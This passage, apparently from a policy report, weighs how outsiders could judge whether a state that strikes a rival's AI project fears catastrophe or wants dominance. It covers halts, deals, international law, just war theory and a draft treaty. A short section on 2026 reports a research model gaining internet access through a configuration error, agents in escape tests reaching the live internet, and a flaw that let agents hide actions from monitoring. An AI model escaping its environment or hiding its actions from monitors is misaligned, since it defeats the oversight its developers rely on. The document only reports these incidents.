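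The opening example could fail for the same reason. If being believed were worth 40 to the government that wants dominance, it would lose 15 by shutting down its project and still come out 25 ahead. The best signals are therefore acts that give up the gains from dominance, because a state that wants dominance cannot fake them and still get it. Permanently dismantling a project would be a much better signal than pausing it until the spring.

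Other countries might also settle for protection without knowing the motive. If an aggressive state would lose more than 50 under some arrangement whenever it tried to dominate the rival, it would have no reason to try. In the model, both kinds of state accept such an arrangement, so the rival can't learn from their acceptance which kind it faces, but it is safe from either.

### Before a strike

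#### Halting its own work

A government that fears a rival's AI could best show that it wants to prevent a catastrophe by halting its own comparable work and letting inspectors confirm the halt. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, it hardly matters who builds it. A government that wanted dominance would resist such a halt, because it would be stopping the project it needed most.

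A country could fake a halt by stopping a training run that was nearly finished anyway, or by moving the work to a secret site. It could also stop training new models while its researchers kept looking for better methods, then catch up quickly when the halt ended. Inspectors would have to account for the country's advanced chips as well as visit the data centres its government named. They would also have to check that the halted work was comparable to its rival's, since a country two years behind gives up little by stopping.

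#### Offering a deal or safety help

A government that sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe should prefer a deal that both sides can check to a war that might fail. One that wants dominance would rather not reach a deal, because a deal would leave the rival's power intact, but it could still make an offer that it expected the rival to refuse. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary's ministers drew up demands that they expected Serbia to reject. Serbia accepted most of them, and Austria-Hungary declared war anyway. An outsider could test an offer on AI by asking whether the government making it would accept the same terms. For example, a government that demands to inspect every large data centre in its rival's territory should be willing to open its own to inspection.

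The order of the steps in a proposed deal matters too. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The American order would have preserved an American monopoly until the new system was working, but a government with no wish to dominate might also have refused to disarm before it could check on the Soviet Union. An AI deal in which both sides stop development on the same day would be easier to interpret.

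An offer of safety help can be evidence that a government fears an accident rather than its rival's power, because the help makes the rival's project more likely to succeed. But the offer could also conceal a means of spying or sabotage. Pakistan accepted American help to secure its nuclear weapons after 2001, but its officials reportedly worried that American devices inside the warheads might contain a secret off switch.

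#### Showing its evidence

A government with a good case has reason to show it to scientists from countries outside the race, while one with a weak case would avoid them or show them only the most alarming documents. In October 1962 the United States showed the United Nations Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which were fairly easy to explain. A stolen safety report would be much harder to interpret. The scientists would also need to see what the government had left out, especially any dissent among its own analysts. The American public heard too little about such dissent before the invasion of Iraq.

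#### Treating allies the same way

A government sincerely trying to prevent a catastrophe should ask its allies for the same precautions it asks of its rival. A government that wanted its own side to dominate would be reluctant to slow an ally's project, and might criticize the project in public while quietly sending it more chips.

This test can't identify a government that wants to dominate its allies too. Such a government would willingly restrain every project except its own, and it would look consistent until someone asked about that exception.

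### During the attack

An attacker that fears one AI project needs to destroy the data centres training the dangerous system, and perhaps the power plants that supply them. Attacks on the rival's navy or political leaders would suggest a wider aim, as they did in Iran in 2026.

Some targets fit either motive. Bombers may have to destroy radar stations and airfields before they can reach a data centre deep inside a large country. An attacker sincerely trying to prevent a catastrophe might even want to kill the engineers, because they could rebuild the project. Warning them to leave the building would look more humane, but they might use the time to send a copy of the model's weights elsewhere.

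Attacking only a rival's best AI project may save many lives, but it is weak evidence that the attacker wants to prevent a catastrophe. An attacker seeking dominance can easily limit itself to the same target, because that project may be all it wants to destroy. If 80% of attackers who sincerely fear a catastrophe and 60% of those seeking dominance would hit only the project, an observer who began with even odds should put the chance of sincerity at 57% after a narrow attack and 33% after a wider one.

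### After the attack

The attacker's conduct after the strike should be more revealing, because its rival is weaker and it can more easily take advantage. A government that had halted its own project could restart it with nobody close behind. If it had wanted dominance all along, it would give up the most by keeping the halt at this point.

An attacker seeking dominance might still fake a halt by being patient. Suppose the rival needs two years to rebuild. The attacker could close its own project for a year, win some praise, and restart a year before the rival has recovered. A sincere government would make the end of its halt depend on a safety advance, such as a control method tested by scientists in other countries, and would let the rival resume under the same rules.

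An attacker that sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe also has no need to keep the rival's models for its own use. It might want to study how dangerous they were, but it could do this jointly with scientists from other countries, in a place where no single government could copy the weights. An attacker seeking dominance would want a private copy, and could easily hide one while handing over the original.

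Taking territory would be harder to excuse as catastrophe prevention, because stopping a training run doesn't require annexing land. An attacker might say its troops had to occupy the sites to prevent rebuilding. That could be true for a few months, but the attacker could use the same reason to justify staying for twenty years.

Finally, the attacker could let outsiders examine the recovered files and judge whether the danger was real. An attacker seeking dominance would fear their verdict, so it might choose friendly reviewers or claim that the bombs had destroyed the important records. Even an honest review would come too late for the state under attack, and if the attacker had by then become too powerful for anyone to resist, it could ignore the verdict.

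### How much would a halt prove?

Suppose an observer begins with even odds that a government threatening a strike is sincere. If it is sincere, there is a 60% chance that it would halt its own project under inspection. If it wants dominance, there is a 10% chance. Among 100 governments of each kind, 60 sincere ones and 10 dominance-seekers would halt, so the probability that a government that halts is sincere is

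60 / (60 + 10) = 86%

Of the governments that carry on, 40 are sincere and 90 want dominance, so the probability that one of them is sincere is 40 / 130, or 31%. A halt is therefore strong evidence of sincerity, but a refusal to halt is weaker evidence against it, because many sincere governments also refuse.

The result depends on the observer's starting estimate. An observer who thought only 30% of such governments were sincere would put the chance that this one is sincere at 72% after a halt and 16% after a refusal. The result depends even more on how often sincere and insincere governments would each halt, as these examples with even starting odds show.

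| Situation | Sincere governments that halt | Dominance-seekers that halt | Chance of sincerity after a halt | Chance of sincerity after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Dominance-seekers learn to fake a halt | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Sincere governments trust their own engineers | 15% | 10% | 60% | 49% |

Adding tests makes up for a weak one only if the new tests catch dominance-seekers that the first one missed. They may not, because a government that halts to deceive observers will usually try to deceive them in other ways too. Suppose that 9 of the 10 dominance-seekers that halted did so to deceive observers, and that those 9, but not the tenth, also agree to show some evidence to foreign scientists. Of the 60 sincere governments that halted, 48 agree, and the rest refuse because they want to protect their spies. The chance that a government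 that passed both tests is sincere is then 48 / 57, or 84%, slightly lower than after the halt alone.

These calculations also divide governments into two kinds, but many would have mixed motives. Such a government might halt its own project for a year but refuse to give up its lead, or spare the rival's navy but keep the rival's models. Observers would learn from such choices roughly how much each motive mattered to it, which may be more useful than knowing whether it was sincere.

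### Why might a sincere state fail the tests?

The last row of the table describes the governments most likely to attack out of fear of a catastrophe. They resemble the two states in the earlier example, each of which put the chance of catastrophe at 2% for its own project and 30% for the other's. Such a government would refuse to halt for much the same reason it wanted to attack, which is that it trusted only its own engineers. The strongest test, willingness to halt, is therefore least reliable when governments disagree most about whose project is dangerous.

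An offer to halt together avoids much of this problem. By its own estimate, the same government would be 27 better off if both sides stopped, so it should want a joint halt however much it trusted its own engineers. Sincere overconfidence could explain a refusal to stop alone, but refusing a joint halt that inspectors could check would be much harder to explain. An offer proves more when it comes from the side that is ahead, because a leader seeking dominance would have to give up its chance of it. A dominance-seeker that was behind would gladly agree, since the halt would stop the leader.

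Some governments that sincerely fear a catastrophe would refuse even a joint halt. They might think that somebody will eventually build superintelligence in secret, and that the world will be safe only if a careful country builds it first. Tan's "saviour premium" describes this reasoning. These governments would want dominance because they feared a catastrophe, so no test could separate the two motives. Other countries would still have good reason to worry about what they did with their power.

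Secrecy can make even a government that sincerely fears catastrophe look as if it wants dominance. Its best evidence might come from an engineer inside the rival's project, who would be in danger if the government showed that evidence to anyone. Urgency can have the same effect. A government that learned only a few days ahead that a rival planned to start an intelligence recursion could hardly arrange an inspection of its own laboratories in time. It might also be afraid to offer a deal, because the offer could prompt the rival to start early.

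An observer should expect less evidence of a preventive motive from a government that really had only days to act, but a government seeking dominance could also claim to be in a hurry. If officials had worried about the project for years, they had time to halt their own work and propose a treaty well before the final week. They could also have given neutral scientists an encrypted copy of their evidence before the attack and released the key afterwards. This would keep the source secret until then and prove that nobody wrote the file after the attack, though it would not prove that the contents were true.

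### Signals the United States could send

*Demonstrating Restraint* predicts that no single American measure would reassure adversaries, but suggests that several together might if the adversaries were already uncertain about American power and intentions.

One proposal is for Congress to require the president to consult it before starting an attack. This would constrain the president a little, since voters might punish a leader who defied Congress more than one who broke a promise to China. The wording would matter, because an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. An unsuccessful 2014 bill would not have covered such an attack, since it applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

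Sabotage of an AI training run would probably be covert, and American law normally requires the president to notify the intelligence committees of Congress before a covert operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight members of Congress, or explain "in a timely fashion" afterwards. If Congress replaced that phrase with a deadline, a foreign government would have slightly more reason to believe an American promise not to sabotage its projects, although it still could not check what Congress had been told.

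The government could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, or let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-designed weapons. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. But anyone with the weights can cheaply train a model to stop refusing requests, so a foreign government would need to know that nobody had altered the model since its inspectors last checked. New rules for AI superweapons might also convince adversaries that such weapons were coming.

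The stronger proposals are more speculative. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, that country could seize or destroy them. Engineers might one day build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. Each side would have an incentive to fool the sensors. *Demonstrating Restraint* accepts that these ideas are far outside current policy and that the United States seems very unlikely to agree to them today.

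Almost all of these signals have two problems. First, AI could make the United States so rich and powerful that today's penalties no longer hurt. A trillion-dollar deposit that might deter a country now could mean little once it has a superintelligence. Second, a restrained government can become aggressive or be replaced by an aggressive one. Suppose the adversary rates the harm to itself from attacking at 10 and from American domination at 100. Even if it fully trusted the current president, it would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance that the American government would turn aggressive before the United States became dominant. Americans elect a president every four years, so a Chinese planner might well think the chance was higher.

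Mazarr proposes that the two countries pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, but he concedes that they trust each other too little for the pledges alone to solve the problem. He wants them to build on the pledges by working together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggests that the United States show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. A pledge not to attack would make a later war for dominance harder to justify, but it would also make it harder to justify an attack that really was meant to prevent a catastrophe.

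The measures that *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses would do little to reassure a government that feared an American accident, because they address only American intentions. The paper deliberately leaves aside the option of not building superintelligence, so the United States could adopt every measure and still race to build it.

### American and Chinese conduct in 2026

Neither country has openly attacked the other's AI projects, so only the tests for the period before a strike apply. The nearest thing to a halt came from a company, OpenAI, which stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some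 of the agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

It announced this on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported on an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the two groups found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its working systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

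The pause is some evidence that OpenAI is serious about controlling its models, because even 11 days matter in a close race and a more careless company might have kept training. It is weak evidence about OpenAI's broader aims, because a company can sincerely fear an accident and still intend to win. OpenAI also had commercial and legal reasons to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers, and it decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic says it also paused some of its riskier work after its own incidents.

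A company's pause is also weak evidence of its government's policy. On 26 September, while OpenAI's training was still suspended, Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An observer in Beijing would have needed to judge OpenAI and the US government separately.

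Foreign officials may not distinguish carefully between AI companies and the US government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Officials who reason this way should in fairness also count a company's pauses as American restraint. But they could reply that the US government might buy the company's models or take control of its project, whatever the company had promised.

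Judged by its willingness to halt its own work, the US government has given outsiders no reason to think that it fears a catastrophe more than it wants to lead. Trump's refusal to halt does not prove that he wants dominance, since he may believe that American laboratories are safe. He told the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", VOA reports. Someone who believes that would see little need to slow AI development or to bomb a Chinese data centre to protect humanity.

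The American record on helping a rival with safety is slightly better. Bessent expects the dialogue to lead to an exchange of testing methods, which could make both Chinese and American models safer, and the planned incident channel could help both countries respond to accidents. But a government that wanted dominance could also take these steps without losing much.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times reports that the new limits cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. A government might impose such limits because it feared either Chinese carelessness or Chinese strength. But Washington did not offer to limit its own laboratories in return, which makes fear of Chinese strength the more plausible explanation.

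China also gives up little by calling for human control of AI, as Xi did in Shenzhen, because it is behind and caution would slow the leader most. China's mandatory security assessments do slow its developers, but they also serve censorship, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears a loss of control. If China stopped its largest training run and let foreign inspectors confirm it, that would be much better evidence.

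Chinese developers' habit of releasing their models' weights is harder to interpret. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see open models as a long-term way to gain power over global AI networks, though this seems an odd way to seek dominance, since anyone can use the models, including Americans. Open release also fits poorly with preventing a catastrophe, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

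Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions is weak evidence of either side's intentions, because a country could satisfy it with an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Some Americans want their government to go much further. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Wang runs AI at Meta, which is still in the race, and Ansari is one of 435 representatives, so neither statement commits the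 United States to anything. A law would bind every American developer, and a president who wanted to resume the race would have to break it or persuade Congress to repeal it. If the law also let foreign inspectors confirm that the developers had stopped, China would have evidence that the United States was not seeking dominance, because a government that was would be very reluctant to accept those terms.

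## Can law, ethics or an outside body settle whether a strike is justified?

A government could pass all of those tests and still have no right to bomb its rival's data centres. Lawyers and philosophers debated preventive attacks long before AI became a concern, but they mostly considered attacks on enemies who meant harm.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

After the Second World War, the founders of the United Nations took the right to resort to force away from individual states and gave it to the Security Council (The National, 2026). Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars states from using or threatening force against another country's territory or independence. Hines sets out the two exceptions in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks*: the Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend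 itself against an armed attack.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it uses force. Those who think it can act sooner usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837, British forces crossed into New York State at night, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died. Britain called the attack self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

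A state that sees enemy bombers taking off can meet Webster's standard, but a state that expects a rival's AI project to go wrong in two years cannot, because it has time to deliberate.

In 2002 George W. Bush's administration tried to loosen the standard. Its National Security Strategy argued that terrorists and hostile states could now strike without visible preparations, so the United States might have to act first even without knowing when or where an attack would come. The document called this preemption, but much of what it described was prevention. The philosopher John Lango quotes its promise that "we will not hesitate to act alone, if necessary" and doubts that preventive action by one state can satisfy the principles of just war.

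In *Preventive War a Useful Tool*, Steinberg (2005) calls the doctrine of preventive war a major departure from agreed rules, but he wants to keep a narrower version of it. One of his examples is using force to stop the spread of a deadly disease. Of his examples, this is the closest to a careless AI project, because an outbreak can also happen without anyone intending it.

Many governments rejected the American position. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, advised states with good evidence for preventive action to take that evidence to the Security Council. It warned against letting states act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

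The UN Security Council has not treated all attackers alike. In June 1981 all its members, including the United States, voted to condemn Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. The same rule applied, but as one of the attackers in 2025, the United States could veto any condemnation.

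### Why a careless project fits badly

Self-defence normally requires an aggressor, but the developers of a reckless AI system have not attacked anyone and do not plan to. A state that wants to stop them can show only that the system is dangerous.

Fear of dominance fits the law slightly better than fear of an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a bid for dominance as aggression, and expect norms to adapt as security officials understand what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Norms may well change, but this change would mainly help a government that feared its rival's success, because an accident would be harder to call aggression.

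The law would remain unclear even after an accident. Suppose an AI system escaped and shut down hospitals in another country. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) explains that, under an influential manual on cyber operations, whether an operation counts as force depends partly on how directly it causes its effects, and that nobody may be able to trace an AI system's actions back to a human intention. Many people could therefore die without it being clear that anyone had attacked their country.

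Cyber sabotage raises fewer legal difficulties for the attacker than bombing does. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the vast majority of cyber operations will probably fall below the threshold for a use of force. A state would not need to claim self-defence for these, although other limits on interfering with a foreign country would still apply. This gives a frightened government another reason to tamper with its rival's training data instead of bombing its facilities, even though tampering could make an accident more likely.

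A separate body of law governs what attackers may hit. According to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), attackers must treat a data centre as civilian unless they have information showing that it contributes effectively to military action or is intended to. Even then, they must weigh the harm to civilians who rely on the same machines. The staff are civilians too, and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* notes that they may lose their protection only if they take a direct part in hostilities.

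The law of targeting oddly favours an attacker that wants to weaken an enemy's forces over one that only wants to prevent an accident. If a company is training a chatbot that might escape its control, and no army has any use for it, a government that strikes the data centre only to prevent an accident would be bombing a civilian building. The same building would be a much more plausible military target if the rival's army were using it to plan missile strikes.

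The Security Council can act whenever it decides that there is a threat to international peace, even if it finds no aggressor. In 2014 it declared that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. It did not authorise force, which would not have helped against a virus, but the decision shows that the Council can treat an unintended danger as a threat to peace. If its members agreed that an AI project was such a threat, they could order the developer to stop and authorise an attack if it refused.

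### The plea of necessity

A state that has broken a rule can sometimes excuse itself by pleading necessity. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it helped create the situation.

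A plea of necessity looks promising for a state that fears an accident, because it does not depend on the other side having done anything wrong. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to happen. In that case, Hungary had pleaded necessity for abandoning its share of a dam project on the Danube, partly on environmental grounds. It lost because the court thought it had other ways to deal with the dangers and had helped to bring the situation about.

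A government that bombed an AI project would probably fail for similar reasons. Experts disagree too widely about loss of control for anyone to show that it is certain, and the government would have to explain why an offer to halt together would not have worked. If it was racing to build the same technology, it would also have helped create the danger.

Even a government that met all these conditions could not use necessity to excuse breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. The ban on aggression is the usual example. Some lawyers see a little more room for small operations. Völkerrechtsblog's *Revisiting the UK's 2011 Rescue of Nationals from Libya* argues that the safety of British citizens probably outweighed a "temporary and constrained" violation of Libya's sovereignty. But evacuating stranded people does much less damage to the other state than destroying data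 centres worth billions.

In *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, Sloane (2012) doubts that Article 25 ever described established law. The court's 1997 judgment cited only the commission's draft as authority, and the commission then cited that judgment to support its final text. Sloane also warns that states can easily abuse the plea, and notes that it has been used to justify preventive war. In the best-known example, Germany's chancellor defended the invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg in August 1914 by telling parliament that necessity knows no law.

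#### The *Torrey Canyon*

There is one peaceful precedent for bombing something to limit an accident. *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* records that on 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, ran aground on the Seven Stones reef between the Scilly Isles and Land's End. The ship flew the Liberian flag and was outside British territorial waters, but its oil threatened the Cornish coast. After other remedies failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil.

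Britain gave no legal justification. It stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No state protested, although a writer in The Spectator (1967) called the accident a "jurist's dream" and wondered whether English law even applied at the rock.

Britain's bombing of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* resembles a sincere strike on a careless AI project in that the crew had not meant to pollute Cornwall and Britain had nothing to gain beyond protecting its beaches. But the ship was already a wreck, no country's territory was involved, and the oil was visible from the shore. An AI developer would want to keep its data centre, its government would regard an attack as an act of war, and both might deny that there was any danger. If Britain had bombed the ship in a foreign port before it leaked, while the captain insisted that the hull was sound, there would surely have been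 protests.

Governments responded to the accident with a 1969 convention that set conditions for intervening in future ones. It lets a coastal state intervene on the high seas after a shipping accident that threatens it with serious pollution. The state must normally consult the ship's home country first, keep its measures in proportion to the danger, and pay for any damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

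### Are careless people legitimate targets?

Philosophers call a person liable to defensive force if something they have done means that using force against them would not wrong them. The usual example is an attacker with a knife, who clearly intends harm. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer allowed states to strike before an attack was imminent, but only if the enemy had shown an intent to injure, was actively preparing, and would become much more dangerous if they waited. A careless AI project might become much more dangerous with time without showing any intent to injure.

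Jeff McMahan (2005) argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that people can be liable without any such intent. He imagines a driver who maintains his car well and drives carefully, but loses control in a freak accident and heads towards a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence, because the driver chose to do something he knew carried a small risk to others. Critics find this harsh on someone who was merely unlucky.

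The leaders of a reckless AI project would have a weaker defence than the driver. If they had read a report giving a 10% chance of catastrophe and carried on without reasonable precautions, they could hardly claim bad luck. The people whose lives they risked would have had no say in the decision and might gain nothing from the project.

This makes a good case for using some force against those leaders, but they would probably not be in the building. A missile would be more likely to kill a security guard or a technician who replaces broken chips, and their share of the responsibility is tiny. An attacker would have to justify their deaths as the lesser evil, which requires much more certainty about the danger than showing that somebody at the company behaved badly does.

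#### How much harm may an attacker risk?

The attacker must also keep the harm in proportion to what it prevents. When the possible loss is human extinction, comparing expected deaths can seem to justify a very dangerous strike for a tiny reduction in risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike would kill 500 people and carry a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million, while an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion. The strike would kill about a million people on average. It would save more than that if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000.

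Nobody can measure the danger of an AI project to one part in 8,000. An official who wanted a war could always find an expert who thought a strike would reduce the danger by that much. Another expert could reply that the strike would increase the danger by the same amount because the survivors would rebuild in haste, or that the bombed system would have prevented a pandemic. When the stakes are this large, whoever chooses the small probabilities can make the calculation come out for or against a strike.

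One remedy is to count only the benefits that the attacker could demonstrate to informed people with no stake in the result. This would rule out most attacks based on guesses. It could also rule out an attack that would have saved everybody, if the evidence was real but too uncertain to persuade outsiders in time. That is a serious drawback, but letting each frightened government trust its own guess would probably cause more wars than it would prevent disasters.

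#### Does right intention matter?

Thomas Aquinas made a right intention one of his conditions for a just war. Some modern philosophers disagree. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an actor's intentions usually do not determine whether an act is permissible. If a government bombed a data centre to gain dominance and happened to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, its bad motive would not change how many lives the strike saved.

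Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in December 1978 was one such case. Vietnam was mainly answering border attacks by a hostile government allied with China, but it also ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killing. Most Cambodians had reason to be relieved, whatever Vietnam's leaders wanted. Vietnamese troops then stayed for about ten years.

Those ten years show why motive still matters even if Scanlon is right. An attacker that wants dominance is less likely to leave when the danger is over. Other countries should therefore treat motive mainly as evidence of what the attacker will do next.

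#### The best case on each side

A defender of preventive force could argue that the old rules rest on the assumption that a country can survive a first attack, such as an air raid, and then defend itself. It may get no such chance after a superintelligence escapes, so a rule that requires it to wait for an attack could lead to its destruction. The defender could add that people don't have to let a neighbour juggle explosives next to a school just because he means no harm, and that no police force exists to stop a great power that does the equivalent.

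An opponent of preventive strikes could answer that the deaths from a strike are nearly certain, while the disaster it is meant to prevent is disputed. The neighbour's explosives are visible, but two competent scientists may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous at all. The attacker may also be running a similar project at home. If it may bomb its rival based on its own estimate of the danger, the rival may do the same, and both would be right to prepare for an attack.

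Opponents of a preventive strike currently have the better argument, at least when a state would be acting alone, because there is so little agreement about the danger. The case for a strike would be stronger if scientists from many countries, including the rival's own, concluded that a particular project was about to go wrong. Someone would have to organise that judgement and make states listen to it.

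### A hearing before and a penalty afterwards

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose a procedure for this. They wrote after the invasion of Iraq, and reject both a blanket ban on preventive force and a free hand for powerful states. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states.
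2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to accept a review afterwards.
3. If the Council approves and the state attacks, an impartial body examines whether its claims were accurate and its force was proportionate.
4. If the review goes against the state, it pays a penalty. States that opposed an attack can also face a penalty if the review finds that they were wrong.
5. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

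A powerful state might lose a review of its strike and refuse to pay, so one proposal is to have it deposit the money in advance. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in 1981 to settle the hostage crisis.

The deposit could discourage governments from using fear of a catastrophe as a pretext for attacking. Suppose, in another invented example, that the deposit is 50, an attack is worth 20 to any government considering one, and the reviewers would rule against 20% of attackers that sincerely feared a catastrophe and 70% of those that wanted dominance. A sincere government would expect to lose 10 of its deposit and would attack, while one that wanted dominance would expect to lose 35 and would not. If the reviewers' rulings were no better than chance, both would expect to lose 25, and neither would attack. If dominance were worth 60, though, a state that wanted it would attack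 despite the risk to its deposit.

The value of an outside review would depend largely on how well reviewers could judge an AI project after it had been bombed. They could not say for certain what the model would have done, but they could check whether the attacker had described its evidence honestly or whether it had left out experts who disagreed.

Penalties for wrongly opposing a strike would work badly for AI. If states blocked a strike and the rival's system then killed everyone, no commission would be left to impose the penalty. The threat of a penalty could deter states only when the possible disaster was smaller, so in the worst cases the scheme would punish only mistaken strikes.

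Appealing to a coalition of democracies has a different weakness, because the coalition would be made up largely of American allies. The United States could ask it to approve bombing a Chinese data centre, but China could not bring the same case against an American one, and would see little reason to respect the verdict.

Lee (2005), in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, disputes that preventive force can be justified in this way. One possible reason for doubt is that a fair hearing improves the evidence against a project without making the people inside it any more responsible. A guard at the data centre, for example, would not deserve death any more after the hearing than before it, although the hearing would reduce the chance that he was killed in a mistaken strike.

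### What would Security Council approval show?

Some political scientists think the Council's approval matters mainly for the information it provides. Erik Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, argues that governments and citizens treat approval as political reassurance that the other great powers will tolerate the operation, so it is unlikely to upset the balance between them.

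Alexander Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that seeking approval from the UN Security Council gives other countries two kinds of information. A state that goes to the Council accepts delay and limits on what it may do, which suggests to foreign leaders that its aims are modest. Because the Council's members have different interests, foreign publics can infer from their approval that the operation probably serves more than one country. Thompson's main example is the Gulf War, in which the Council authorised force in November 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and the American-led coalition stopped after doing so.

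The two wars against Iraq fit this account. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 war, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 war, which the Council had not approved. But the wars also differed in other ways, since Iraq had invaded a neighbour in 1990 and Saudi Arabia had obvious reasons to help pay for the first war.

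By the same reasoning, a state that feared a careless AI project in a small country should go to the Council. If the United States, China and Russia all agreed that a company there had to stop, it would be hard to call the operation a bid for dominance by any one of them.

However, the most likely attackers and targets are the United States and China, and both hold vetoes on the Security Council. A permanent member must abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but not from votes on force. China would veto an American strike on its own laboratories whether or not the evidence was good, so observers could not judge the evidence by that veto. They could still learn something from how the other members voted, because support from Brazil, India and France would suggest a better case than support from close American allies alone.

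Buchanan and Keohane suggest a partial way around the veto, borrowed from the lawyer Thomas Franck. The Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, so that any nine of its fifteen members could pass them. They also quote the scholar Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse that stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. China would still have nuclear weapons if it were outvoted, and the veto exists because of such weapons.

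### A treaty that permits force

States could agree on limits before anyone crosses them. In March 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if someone outside the agreement built one, and he thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. He also asked that nobody frame the issue as a conflict between national interests.

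Yudkowsky would have stopped American laboratories as well as foreign ones, so his plan was not a covert attempt to keep the United States ahead. But in his opinion column, he did not explain who would examine the evidence or what would happen to a country that bombed the wrong building.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since filled in many of these details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from inspectors representing the United States and China.

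Anyone who broke these limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence. Enforcers would only have to establish how much computing a project had used, not whether its developers were reckless, which is hard to judge from abroad. But they would treat a careful developer above the limit the same as a careless one.

If there were credible evidence of a violation, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. These would be a last resort, except in emergencies. The attacker would have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims, and it would have to stop once the members confirmed that the threat was over. Other members would promise not to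 retaliate against a proper action. The attacker would therefore agree in advance to much of the conduct that might distinguish an attack meant to prevent catastrophe from a war for dominance.

| Proposal | What could lead to force | Who decides | What follows |
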